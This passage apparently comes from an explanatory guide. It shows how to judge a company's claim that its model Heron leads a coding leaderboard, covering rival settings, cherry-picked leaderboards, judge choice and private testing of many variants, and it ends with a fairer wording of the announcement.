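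| How did the rival run? | Its newest version, at a comparable cost | An old version or a low reasoning setting. The lead may disappear in a fair rerun |
| Why this leaderboard? | The company named it in advance | It was the only one of eight that Heron led. An equally good model would lead at least one 99.6% of the time |
| Who judged the answers? | Users who didn't know the models' names | A judge the company picked after trying several. The lead may come from the judge's preferences |
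| What did users ask for? | The kind of work the reader needs | Short exercises, when the reader maintains a large program. The score says little about that work |

If the company tested ten variants, the reader can estimate how much luck raised the score and subtract that amount. But if the users asked only for short exercises, the score measures performance only on those, and the reader needs a different test to judge other kinds of work.

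Suppose the company replies that customers get the tested model, that CodeVote chose the opponents, and that the rival ran at comparable settings. It adds that it privately tested ten nearly identical variants, and that half of Heron's 3,000 votes came from that test. Choosing the best of ten variants at 1,500 votes each would inflate the score by about 14 points on average, and including the 1,500 new votes would halve that to seven. The estimated lead would then fall from 20 points to about 13, or one and a half standard errors. If the rival's developer also tested ten variants in the same way, the two biases would roughly cancel and the estimated lead would return to 20 points.

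Finally, the company says it checked eight leaderboards and that most of CodeVote's prompts are short exercises. A fair version of its announcement would read, "CodeVote's users slightly preferred Heron's answers to those of its nearest rival on short coding exercises, by a margin that may be due to chance." A customer choosing a model for a large program should give that result very little weight, and could learn more by trying both models on 50 of its own tasks.
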